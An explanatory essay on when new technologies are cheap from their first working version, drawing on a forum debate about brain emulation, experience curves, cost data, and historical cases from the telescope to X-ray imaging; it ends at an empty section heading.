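# Technologies that are cheap from the start: when a capability skips the expensive early stage

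## What does it mean to skip the expensive stage?

New technologies usually reach people in stages. At first, nobody has the capability. Then it exists, but only governments, laboratories or the very rich will pay for it. After some years or decades, the cost falls far enough for ordinary people to use it too. A technology skips the expensive stage when the first version that works is already cheap enough for ordinary users to want it. Few writers have treated this as a subject of its own, and one early statement of the question comes from a comment thread.

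In February 2010, several people on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and future technology, were arguing about whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes this as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found substantial obstacles in each capability emulation requires: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model with a real or simulated body.

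One participant in the thread expected emulations to exist for quite a while before running one cost less than hiring a human engineer. They compared emulations to portable telephones, which took many years to go from a car-mounted device costing thousands of dollars to something everyone carries. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, and by the thread's count as many glial cells (the brain's other main cell type) and 10<sup>15</sup> connections. The participant argued that computing all of that in real time would stay expensive for a long time, even if computers kept improving at their historical pace.

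One commenter argued that brain emulation need not go through an expensive stage. Suppose running a brain takes 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second, which the commenter thought was a very high estimate. Computers would have that capacity by about 2040 on the projections of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which the commenter advised treating with skepticism. But the software might not arrive until 2050, and by then anyone with a couple of hundred dollars could run an emulation. Another comment said that technologies usually go from impossible, to possible for a fortune, to affordable, and suggested that emulation could skip the second stage.

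The two camps could have agreed about every computer price and still disagreed, because their dispute depends on which requirement is met last. One person in the thread listed the requirements as a detailed enough scan, enough processing power, and enough knowledge of the brain at the microscopic level to write the program. That person admitted not knowing which would be met last, and someone who replied guessed it would be the knowledge.

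### Cost, price and break-even

At one point in the thread, a participant asked another to put numbers on "cheap". The request was fair because one side was comparing the cost to an engineer's salary and the other to a couple of hundred dollars, so the same technology could be cheap by one standard and ruinously expensive by the other.

Development cost is the one-time expense of making a capability work. For a new board game, it covers the months of design and play-testing. Unit cost is the expense of each further copy or use, such as the cardboard, ink and box for each copy of the game. Price is what the buyer pays, and it can be far above or below unit cost. A patented pill that costs cents to make may sell for hundreds of dollars while the patent lasts, and some makers sell printers at a loss because they expect to earn the money back on ink. A high price is therefore weak evidence that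 a technology is in its expensive stage.

The break-even price is the unit cost below which an ordinary user gains by adopting, given the best alternative that user has. For example, a household might spend $10 a week at a laundrette when it could wash at home for $2 a week in water and power. A washing machine would save it $8 a week, or roughly $4,200 over ten years. Ignoring interest and repairs, the household gains from any machine that costs less than that. If the laundrette halves its charges, the saving drops to $3 a week and the break-even price to about $1,600, even though the machine is the same.

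If an engineer costs $100 an hour, an emulation that does the same work at the same speed breaks even at a running cost of $100 an hour. At ten times human speed, it breaks even at $1,000 an hour. If another machine already does an hour of the engineer's work for $5, the emulation has to do it for less.

The word "ordinary" matters in this definition because almost any new technology that works finds a few buyers who will pay an enormous amount for it. Having customers therefore does not show that the expensive stage is over. That stage lasts as long as the capability costs more than it is worth to most of the people who could use it.

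### Ingredients and overhangs

An ingredient is anything a capability needs before it can work, including materials, machines, instruments and knowledge. Bread, for example, needs flour, water, yeast, an oven and a baker who knows to let the dough rise. The last ingredient is the one that becomes available latest, and it determines when the capability arrives.

While a technology is missing one last ingredient, the others may become plentiful and cheap. The stock that builds up is called an overhang. When a programmer writes the first phone app that can identify a bird from its song, the program is the only new ingredient. Many people already have the microphones and processors it needs, in phones they bought for other reasons.

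The term "overhang" comes from forecasting about artificial intelligence. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which, by the time anyone has the software for powerful AI, there are already enough computers to run many such systems. In the opposite case, the software comes first, and people build the first such system while it is still very expensive. Anders Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 (2010), pointed out that the idea also applies to brain emulation if neuroscience turns out to be the bottleneck. Some writers call a surplus of computers an "algorithmic overhang", after what is missing, but naming an overhang after what is in surplus is clearer.

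In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a 100-megahertz personal computer of a type sold in 1994. So desktop computers powerful enough to match Deep Blue were on sale three years before the match, but their owners lacked the program. This overhang is visible only in hindsight, though. Programmers in 1994 probably could not have written Stockfish, because its developers refined it by playing huge numbers of test games on later, faster machines. Hardware that can run a capability may therefore be abundant even when there isn't enough hardware to develop it.

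Overhangs may also be uncommon. AI Impacts asked whether other technologies had had one, and the answer was no. A reader suggested that this is because many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself. Computers are unusual because they get cheaper even if nobody is working on the capability that will eventually use them. A part with no other use doesn't get cheaper in this way, because nobody has a reason to make it in bulk until the capability exists.

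### The test for a skip

In these terms, the question from 2010 is whether the unit cost was already below the break-even price at the first working demonstration, which we can check in historical records.

If *c* is the unit cost at that moment and *b* is the break-even price, the technology skipped the expensive stage when *c* is less than *b*. If *c* is greater, the cost still has to fall by a factor of *c*/*b*. If unit cost halves every *h* years and *b* stays constant, the expensive stage lasts *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*c*/*b*) years. For example, if a capability starts out a thousand times too expensive and its cost halves every two years, it takes about twenty years to become worthwhile for ordinary users.

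The test does not count development cost. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a vaccine against tooth decay. The first dose that works costs $2 to make and saves the average person $500 in dental bills, so the vaccine passes by a factor of 250. The company does well if it has a hundred million customers, since the research then comes to $100 each, but it loses a fortune if it has only a million and the research comes to $10,000 each. The vaccine passes either way, because once the research money is spent, each further dose still costs $2. A rival treatment that cost only $1 million to develop would fail if each course cost $50,000 to produce.

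Because the test leaves out development cost, it misses capabilities that would be cheap to copy but that nobody will pay to develop. It applies only once a capability exists and the research money is spent, when the remaining question is how many people can afford it.

The test also requires deciding what counts as one unit, and for brain emulation the result can depend on that choice. In a later online discussion, one commenter expected uploading (an informal name for emulation) to be expensive and scarce at first, like most new things, and could think of no serious counterexample that involved specialised hardware. Another replied that most software needs no special hardware. A third suspected that the two were talking about different things, and that the specialised hardware in question was the brain scanner. Scanning a brain and running the emulation are separate costs. Someone who wants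 their own brain emulated has to pay for a scan, so the scan belongs in the unit cost. An employer who wants a thousand copies of one good engineer needs a single scan, which works like a development cost, and each further copy takes only computer time. The first emulation could therefore pass the test for the employer but fail it for the private customer.

The test also depends on what counts as "working". Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. They call this a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces those outputs through the same internal causes. The diary model would be cheap from its first day, but it shouldn't count as brain emulation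 skipping the expensive stage. Speed raises a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs slower or faster than the original, so a model running at a thousandth of human speed would qualify as a scientific achievement but be too slow to do an engineer's job. The test should use the first demonstration that can do the job used to set the break-even price.

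### Two lookalikes

Some technologies appear to have been cheap from the start because their expensive stage happened out of sight. A firm might get a new kind of battery working in 2030 at $2 million each, tell nobody, spend six years bringing the cost down, and then put it on sale for $40. The battery would have had a six-year expensive stage, but buyers would have seen only the $40 product. The test detects that stage only if it counts from the first working battery rather than the first sale. People outside the firm would be just as surprised as by a true skip, though the firm would have had six years' notice.

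If this correction is applied too strictly, almost no technology will count as having skipped the expensive stage, because nearly every prototype costs more than the product that follows. A better test is what a second copy would have cost the day after the first one worked, with the same tools and knowledge. An engineer may spend three months soldering a prototype by hand, but most of that time goes into working out the design. If a second one would have taken an afternoon and $30 of parts, the three months were development cost, and the device may well have skipped the expensive stage. If a second copy of the battery would also have cost $2 million, the firm was in the expensive stage, regardless of what it told the public.

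In other cases the expensive stage happened publicly, but with an earlier method and under another name. Computer chess at the level of a world champion first required a supercomputer. Stockfish, a free program, later made it far cheaper by reaching that level on an old home computer. Stockfish seems to have skipped the expensive stage only if the history starts with Stockfish. To avoid this error, one has to define the capability by what it does for the user and then look for the first method of any kind that did it.

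That definition can also become too broad. If the capability is "getting sums done", the pocket calculator had a costly stage thousands of years long, staffed by clerks. But the three stages begin with a period in which nobody can do the thing, and people could always do sums. The new capability was a pocket-sized machine that could do them. The clerks' wages still matter because hiring clerks is the alternative that sets the break-even price. An engineer's salary plays the same role in the argument about brain emulation.

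## Why do most technologies start out expensive?

Calculators, microwave ovens, digital watches and television remote controls were all expensive when they first went on sale. Quartz converted the launch prices of a range of gadgets into today's money and found that first models were expensive in every decade. The physicist Freeman Dyson made the same point about more important inventions, writing in 1999 that telephones, cars, television and computers began as "expensive toys for the rich" (quoted in American Heritage's *The Twenty-First Century is Calling*).

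A launch price can be well above unit cost, but the unit cost of a new technology usually starts high too.

### The keenest buyer

The parts for a hypothetical device get cheaper every year because other industries use them, so the cost of building one halves every three years. A dozen observatories would pay $1 million for the device, a few hundred hospitals would pay $50,000, and millions of households would pay $200. Nobody builds one while it costs $4 million. When the cost falls to $1 million, somebody builds one for an observatory. The cost must then fall by a factor of 5,000 before households will buy one, which takes about 37 years.

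The first version therefore appears at close to the highest price anyone will pay, even if its makers are perfectly efficient. How long the expensive stage lasts depends on how fast the cost falls and how much more the keenest buyer will pay than an ordinary one. If the observatories had valued the device at only $400, it would have appeared much later, but households could have bought it just three years after that.

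Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the cost of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Solar power was first put to practical use in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. A satellite can't plug into the grid, so its builders would pay a price that made no sense for a house. By 2013 a watt cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation.

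This argument assumes that someone could have built a technology earlier by spending more, which isn't always true. *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, an essay on why inventions arrive when they do, separates inventions that depended on a change in prices from those that depended on a new insight. The essay puts the printing press in the first group. Before Europe had cheap paper, a 150-page book took the skins of 12 sheep, and the parchment cost far more than the writing, so a faster way of writing would have saved little. European paper production got going in the 1300s, and presses with movable type followed a century later. Edison's lightbulb belongs to the second group, because people already wanted better lighting and many inventors had tried and failed to provide it.

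The sorting is open to dispute. One commenter replied that Gutenberg's cheap way of casting durable metal type was itself the insight that made printing profitable. But the distinction matters for the keenest-buyer argument. If a device depends on an insight nobody has had yet, even the richest buyer can't get it early, so the argument gives no reason to expect a high starting price.

### Experience curves

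Costs also fall because manufacturers get better at making things. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that the cost of building a given model of airplane in a given plant falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is the experience curve, also known as Wright's law:

*Y* = *aX*<sup>−*w*</sup>

Here *X* is the number of units made so far, *Y* is the unit cost at that point, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*w*</sup>, so the fractional saving per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2<sup>−*w*</sup>. Engineers still use the formula for machines that hardly exist yet. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

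Suppose the first unit costs $1 million and the learning rate is 20%, which makes *w* about 0.32. The second unit costs $800,000 and the fourth $640,000. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the first unit's cost, which is about $107,000. Ten more doublings bring the cost to about $11,500, but reaching that point requires making more than a million units in total.

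Each doubling requires making as many units as have been made so far, and someone has to buy them. In the earlier example, sales to a dozen observatories would bring the cost down only to about $450,000 at this learning rate. The hospitals won't buy until it reaches $50,000, which would take about 11,000 units through experience alone. Unless the parts keep getting cheaper or someone is willing to sell at a loss, only astronomers will use the device.

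### How well do the curves predict?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised version of Moore's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however many units people make. A formula that combined the two fit past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

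The two laws perform similarly because production of most of these technologies grew at a fairly steady percentage each year. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 7% fall per year. The laws' predictions differ only for technologies whose production speeds up, stalls or shrinks, and the database had too few of those to show which law predicts better.

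The expected errors in cost forecasts can be large. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how such errors should grow with time by treating cost as a random walk that drifts downward, so that a bad year isn't automatically made up later. They tested this with more than 6,000 hindcasts, each based on only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew roughly as the model predicted. For solar panels, their formula implies a typical error of about a factor of two after ten years. It also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond,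 Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test of Wright's law on 51 products, in which the method again predicted the size of its errors reasonably well.

Costs fell at very different rates. In Farmer and Lafond's data, milk got about 2% cheaper each year, solar panels about 10%, and transistors about 40%. They began with 66 technologies but kept only the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. The 13 they left out included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

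The excluded technologies may be more typical than the included ones. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Their examples include carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in the 50 years the oil industry has used it. A technology that starts out expensive may therefore never become affordable.

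Experts can also underestimate how fast a technology's cost is already falling. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would drop between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

The newest large study, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), suggests that whether a cost falls depends on which part of the technology it comes from. The study uses about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the cost of installing them have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. The likely reason is that manufacturers made wind power cheaper by building bigger turbines, which are harder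 to put up, while solar panels stayed about the same size. If these trends continue, wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power will reach about $8 by 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer say it is still an open question whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts better.

### Does production cause the fall?

An experience curve shows that cost falls as production rises, but the lower cost may be causing the higher production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Something else could also cause both, such as better materials from another industry. These explanations are very hard to separate in ordinary data, because production, experience and time all increase together.

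US military production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of experience on costs from other causes, because the military ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and its orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) gathered 152 monthly records of the labour that went into ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data for more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the fall in cost to growing experience and about half to a general trend that would have continued without it.

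Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. We would expect this if experience, meaning the total built so far, matters more than the monthly rate. However, an earlier study of the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers found that productivity stopped growing when production was cut back. Lafond and colleagues say that this result doesn't hold across their larger data set, though they also find that some products responded to experience much more than others.

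So production does cause part of the fall in costs, at least for wartime equipment. But "experience" here includes everything that tends to grow with output, including research and better machinery. Way and colleagues go further and say that experience doesn't directly lower costs. They consider it useful mainly because it is easy to measure and is correlated with things that do lower costs, such as effort and research spending.

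Some costs fall before there is any production to learn from. Funk and Magee studied technologies that improved substantially before anyone sold them commercially. Funk's later summary, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), covers 13 science-based technologies, including organic solar cells, quantum-dot displays and quantum computers. He credits most of their rapid gains to new materials that made better use of the underlying physics.

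This kind of progress lets a technology skip the expensive stage only if the progress comes before the first working version. For example, if researchers make the materials cheaper before anyone can build a working display, the first one may already be cheap.

### Factories and scale

Suppose a craftsman can make a new kind of hearing aid by hand for $5,000. A factory would cost $50 million, after which each hearing aid would take only $50 of labour and materials. If a thousand people want one, the factory version costs $50,050 each, so the craftsman is cheaper. If a million people want one, the factory version costs $100 each. The factory becomes cheaper at about 10,000 customers.

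The cost of the factory is part of the unit cost, spread over every copy. It isn't a development cost, because the hearing aid already works before anyone builds the factory. This can leave a new product stuck, because it needs a large market to become cheap but has to be cheap to attract one. An investor can solve this problem by betting on future customers, and a government can solve it by placing a large order, as the US did in wartime.

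Economies of scale are easy to mistake for learning, because a firm that has made a lot of something has usually built bigger plants too. The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, were for years a standard example of workers learning on the job. According to Lafond and colleagues, the economist Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that investment in it accounted for most of the improvement in labour productivity.

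Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula based purely on scale, in which cost depends only on the current year's production. Its short-term forecasts were slightly worse than those from Wright's law. The researchers concluded that learning and scale both matter. The distinction makes little difference to the first buyer, because the maker has neither experience nor large-scale production.

### From the Human Genome Project to the $100 genome

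The cost of reading a person's complete DNA has gone through all of this within about a generation. Before the Human Genome Project, nobody could do it at any price. The project, an international public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, cost roughly $3 billion. Much of that money paid to develop maps, methods and machines that scientists could use for every later genome.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of genome sequencing at the centres it funds. Its *Cost Categories* includes labour, chemicals, data processing, overheads and a share of machine prices, so the figure is close to a true unit cost. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, gives about $95 million per genome in September 2001 and around $500 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of 190,000, halving about every 14 months. The series isn't adjusted for inflation, so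 the real fall was even larger.

The fall in DNA sequencing costs looks little like a smooth experience curve. A new generation of sequencing machines arrived in 2008, and DataHub describes a decade of cost reduction happening in a single year. This biggest single drop came from replacing the old method, and no amount of practice with that method would have achieved it. Of all the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, sequencing had both the fastest average fall in cost and the largest year-to-year swings.

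Prices have continued to fall since the NHGRI series ended. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), published by Complete Genomics, which sells sequencing machines, describes a drop from $1,000 per genome to less than $100. That is roughly a millionth of the 2001 cost, but the two figures may not cover the same things. NHGRI warns that companies and research centres account for sequencing costs differently, and a seller has a reason to choose a low number.

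When the expensive stage ended depends on the user. A doctor who would otherwise order $3,000 of narrower tests gains from a $500 genome sequence. A healthy person curious only about their ancestry may not gain from one even at $100, if a cheaper test that reads a small part of their DNA would be enough.

### Early versions are also poor

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2011 that the first version of an invention usually brings little economic benefit, and that most of the value comes from later improvement. He was replying to fellow economist Tyler Cowen, who had claimed that official statistics understate growth in periods when many new goods appear. Caplan reasoned that if new goods are nearly useless at first, the statistics don't understate growth by much when those goods appear.

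His examples were about quality as much as price. The VIC-20 home computer he owned in the early 1980s couldn't even work as a usable word processor. The first petrol cars were luxuries for millionaires, and they took decades to become practical transport, then decades more to become reasonably safe and reliable. Thirty years after the Wright brothers flew, planes were still too bumpy and dangerous for most passengers, so trains and ships dominated long-distance travel.

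Poor quality prolongs the expensive stage because it lowers the break-even price. A car that reliably replaces a horse is worth at least what its owner would have spent on the horse. If the car breaks down every third trip, the owner has to keep the horse as well, and the car saves almost nothing. The car's cost therefore exceeds its worth by more than its price suggests. Cost records tend to leave out changes in quality. Farmer and Lafond point out that their data include television sets, which improved enormously, so a fall in the price of a set captures only part of the progress.

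Poor quality can also hold back an invention that depended on a new insight. *Two Kinds of Technology Change* gives the Wright brothers' airplane as an example of such an invention and says that adoption followed rapidly. This seems to conflict with Caplan's account of air travel, but both can be right if a few eager users took up flying quickly while most travellers kept taking trains.

Caplan asked why anyone would buy a technology while it was still worse than the old one. One reason, he said, was that a new product needs to be better for only one purpose to win a few customers. But he thought the main reason was that some people want to use the technology of the future long before it is ready. They are the most eager buyers and will accept a bad product as well as a high price.

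He then asked readers for counter-examples, inventions that were "great out the gate", and tentatively suggested the iPhone and iPad. Several readers rejected both because touchscreens, handheld organisers and smartphones had existed for years. The first person to reply proposed antibiotics, adding that they get worse the longer people use them.

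## Which inventions were cheap from the start?

Caplan's readers on Econlib also proposed fire, toilet paper, the telegraph and the smallpox vaccine. Some of these can't be checked; nobody knows what the first fire cost, for example. The test requires the date of the first working demonstration, the cost of a second copy at that time, and the best alternative people had. Six inventions have records that come close to providing all three: the telescope, smallpox vaccination, ether anaesthesia, X-ray imaging, oral rehydration for cholera, and dexamethasone for severe COVID-19.

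Five of the six inventions are medical. People will pay a great deal to avoid severe pain or death, so the break-even price in medicine is high, which makes the test easier to pass. All six were chosen because they look like skips, so they can't be used to estimate how common skips are.

### The telescope (1608)

In September 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker from Middelburg in the Dutch province of Zeeland, travelled to The Hague with a tube that made distant things look close. Within days he had shown it to Maurits of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army. Observers in Maurits's tower could use it to see a clock in Delft, 10 kilometres away, and church windows in Leiden, 23 kilometres away.

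Lipperhey asked for 1,000 guilders per telescope. *The origins of the telescope* (van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010) reports that the government bargained him down to 900 guilders for three, which was still enough for him to buy the house next door. A few years earlier, Simon Stevin, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, had an allowance of 600 guilders a year in Maurits's household. At 300 guilders, each telescope cost half of Stevin's yearly allowance.

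The price of 300 guilders doesn't show that telescopes went through an expensive stage, because the unit cost was probably far lower. The government was also paying for secrecy, since Lipperhey had to agree not to make telescopes for anyone else. It had also ordered a harder instrument to make than the one he brought, with a tube for each eye and lenses of rock crystal or the very best glass.

The original telescope was a single tube with a convex lens at the far end and a concave lens near the eye. Spectacle makers already sold both kinds, convex for people who couldn't see close up and concave for those who couldn't see far away. The government refused Lipperhey's patent application because within two weeks two other people had said they could make the same thing. One of them, Jacob Metius of Alkmaar, admitted that he had used very bad materials and that his telescope was worse than Lipperhey's.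 His example suggests that a craftsman could make a crude telescope for little more than the price of two spectacle lenses and a tube.

The speed of copying also suggests a low cost. By December the French ambassador had found a military engineer who could copy the telescope, and told his king that this wasn't very difficult. Parisians could buy telescopes by April 1609. Travellers had shown them in Milan by May and in Padua by July, and one had reached Naples by August. Willach and van Helden write in *Long Route to the Invention of the Telescope* that nobody had a telescope in the summer of 1608 and everyone had one a year later. "Everyone" is an exaggeration, but Galileo and several other astronomers had one by the end of 1609.

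Europeans had worn spectacles since the thirteenth century, but Rolf Willach's measurements of surviving lenses show that makers couldn't grind them well enough for a recognisable telescopic image until the early decades of the sixteenth century. Even then, only a small area in the middle of each lens had an accurate shape. Willach thinks the missing step was to cover the outer part of the front lens, leaving a small hole, at almost no cost. Mathematicians who wanted to magnify distant objects were instead trying wide lenses and mirrors, which the optical theory of the time favoured but no craftsman could shape accurately.

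A simple spyglass therefore probably passes the test, at least for people who had a use for it, such as soldiers and ships' captains, who would otherwise have had to climb a tower or send a scout. Most other people had less to gain, and sales in Paris show only that some of them would pay for one.

The starting date is also debatable. In 1538 the Italian scholar Girolamo Fracastoro wrote that a person looking through two eyeglasses, one over the other, would see everything larger and closer. If his arrangement counts as a telescope, the invention is seventy years older but was no more expensive.

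Astronomers needed a better instrument than the first spyglasses, which magnified about three times. Galileo spent months improving his lens-making before he reached twenty times in late 1609. Telescopes this powerful needed much more accurate lenses than spectacles did, so astronomers may have faced an expensive stage that ship's captains did not. The long and costly earlier development of lens-making isn't part of the telescope's cost, because people had already paid for it by buying spectacles.

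### Smallpox vaccination (1796)

Smallpox caused roughly a tenth of all deaths in the eighteenth century. *Edward Jenner*, a review of the physician's work, describes variolation, the best protection available before him. A practitioner used a lancet to put fresh matter from a smallpox sore under a healthy person's skin. That person usually had a mild case and was then immune.

Variolation was already simple. *Vaccines Through Centuries* recounts that in 1759 the physician William Heberden, with Benjamin Franklin's support, published a pamphlet with instructions meant to let anyone perform it. The main drawback was the risk of death, which *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts at 0.5% to 2%. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports one early British series with 17 deaths among 897 people, or about 1.9%.

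On 14 May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, did something very similar with cowpox, a much milder disease. He took pus from an infected milkmaid and used it to inoculate an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. Six weeks later he tested the procedure by exposing the boy to smallpox, and the boy didn't fall ill (DiMaio, 2016, *Thank You, Edward. Merci, Louis*). Jenner then repeated the procedure on others, including his own children.

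The first vaccinations each took a lancet, a little pus and a few minutes of a doctor's time. Vaccination cost about as much as variolation and was far less risky, so a parent who chose it would pay little or nothing extra and might avoid a one-in-53 chance of killing the child. It also cost close to nothing to develop, so it was clearly cheap from the start.

Whether vaccination counts as a separate skip is harder to decide, because it depends on what the new capability was. If it was immunity to smallpox, people in China and India had it from about the tenth century through variolation. Jenner made it safer, and vaccination shouldn't count separately. If it was immunity without catching smallpox, it began with cowpox. Under either definition, there is no apparent early period when only the rich could afford the materials.

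Sweden gives a rough indication of how much the improvement mattered. Swedish doctors introduced variolation in 1754 and several recommended it, but it never became widespread. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* reports that vaccination became generally accepted after Jenner published his results in 1798. The two procedures used the same tool and required similar skill, so the danger of variolation had probably put people off more than its price.

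Vaccine was hard to get because cowpox broke out only now and then, and a doctor in a town without infected cows had nothing to vaccinate with. Vaccinators got around this by taking matter from one vaccinated person's arm and putting it into the next person's, so each patient could supply the next. A dose may therefore have been expensive in a place that had no cowpox and nearly free once the first patient there had a sore.

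### Ether anaesthesia (1846)

*Ether in the developing world* reports that poor people in Britain sometimes drank an ounce of ether when they couldn't get alcohol, long before surgeons used it. This is good evidence that the drug was cheap. The botanist Valerius Cordus had made it in 1540 by distilling sulphuric acid with fortified wine. By the early nineteenth century, doctors were using it for chest complaints and colic, and American students were inhaling it for fun at parties called ether frolics.

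On 16 October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* reprints the account of the surgeon, Dr Warren. Morton arrived half an hour late because he had been modifying his inhaler, a glass globe with a tube attached. The patient breathed from the tube and seemed to fall asleep after four or five minutes. Warren made a cut two to three inches long, and the patient showed no sign of pain. Later in the operation the patient began to move and cry out.

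The first public demonstration was imperfect, but the alternatives were alcohol, opium, ice and being held down. Morton's method needed a small amount of a drug people drank for pleasure, a reusable glass vessel and somebody to hold it. Even without a hospital bill to confirm it, the extra cost was very likely far less than a patient would have paid to avoid the pain.

The ingredients of ether anesthesia had been available for decades. Robinson, in *Anæsthesia in Dental Surgery* (1855), quotes a patient who inhaled two spoonfuls of ether for a chest complaint in 1796 and soon fell asleep. Inhalers existed by 1816. *Remarks upon the History and Introduction of Anesthesia in Surgery*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, says that several people had probably made someone insensible to pain between 1820 and 1846 without following it up. It attributes the lack of follow-up to ignorance, fear,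 and a general belief that painless surgery was impossible.

The fear was reasonable. Robinson reports that the surgeon Benjamin Brodie doubted ether was safe because guinea pigs and other animals he gave the vapour to fell unconscious and died. Someone still had to learn that a dose could stop pain without stopping breathing. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, knew this by 1842, when he used ether while removing a tumour from a patient's neck, but he didn't publish until 1849. Dating the invention to Long's work moves it back four years but doesn't change its cost.

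Morton and the chemist Charles Jackson filed for a patent on the use of ether in November 1846. *A history of the shared airway* reports that doctors and dentists were so angry that the two men soon dropped their claim and let everyone use the method. If they had enforced it, high prices might have made ether look like an expensive technology for years, even though each dose cost very little to provide.

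Ether anaesthesia spread about as fast as ships could carry the news. Gordon and James (2023), in *A brief history of anaesthesia in South Africa*, report that doctors in Cape Town were using ether by April 1847, six months after the Boston demonstration. In Britain, John Snow began giving anaesthetics the same year and later anaesthetised more than 148 children for cleft lip repairs. Surgeons had previously completed some of these repairs in as little as 20 seconds, and they could now work more slowly.

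Ether has the strongest claim among the older cases. Removing the pain from surgery was cheap immediately. But an anaesthetic is useful only with an operation, so if the capability is a painless operation, its unit cost includes the surgeon's fee, and many people who wanted a painless operation in 1847 couldn't have afforded one.

### X-ray imaging (1895)

Wilhelm Röntgen, a German physicist, discovered X-rays on 8 November 1895 while experimenting with a Crookes tube, a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. When high voltage from an induction coil drove a current through the tube, it gave off invisible rays that passed easily through flesh but much less easily through bone. A photographic plate behind a hand recorded the shadow of its bones.

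Cattell, in *Roentgen's Discovery* (May 1896), listed the X-ray apparatus as a Ruhmkorff coil (a type of induction coil), a Crookes tube, and an ordinary photographic plate. Physicists had bought the coils and tubes to study electricity, and the plates were sold mainly to photographers. According to a review in *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, Herbert Jackson had even been working with a "focus tube", an early improvement that X-ray users later adopted everywhere, before Röntgen discovered X-rays.

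A laboratory that owned a coil and a tube had to pay only for a photographic plate and some electricity to make a second X-ray picture. Laboratories began making these pictures at once. Cattell wrote that experiments had confirmed the value of the discovery within a month of its announcement, and *The Röntgen Ray* describes physicists all over the world taking up the work as soon as Röntgen published. According to *Medical Imaging*, scientists published 1,044 articles on X-rays in the first year.

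Doctors saw the use of X-rays just as quickly. Another article called *Roentgen’s Discovery*, from March 1896, suggested using them to locate bullets, tell fractures from dislocations and find objects that patients had swallowed. Until then a doctor had to feel for a break through the skin, push a probe into the wound, or cut the patient open. A patient with a bullet in the leg would have paid far more than the price of a photographic plate to avoid a blind search for it.

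But most doctors didn't own an induction coil, so their cost per picture included a share of the equipment. Suppose a coil and a tube cost £50 and lasted for 500 pictures. A busy city hospital would pay 2 shillings per picture for equipment, while a country doctor who saw only ten suitable patients before the tube failed would pay £5. The same equipment might therefore pass the test for the hospital and fail it for the country doctor in the same year.

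X-ray imaging is therefore a less certain case than ether. It was cheap from the first day for people who already had the apparatus, but for anyone else the cost depended on how many patients could share a machine. The early accounts also left out the injuries that repeated exposure caused to patients and operators, which nobody yet understood.

X-ray imaging had no expensive early stage of its own. Physics departments had paid to develop the coils and vacuum tubes it used, but for other purposes, and before November 1895 no one could buy a picture of the bones in a living hand at any price.

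### Oral rehydration for cholera (late 1960s)

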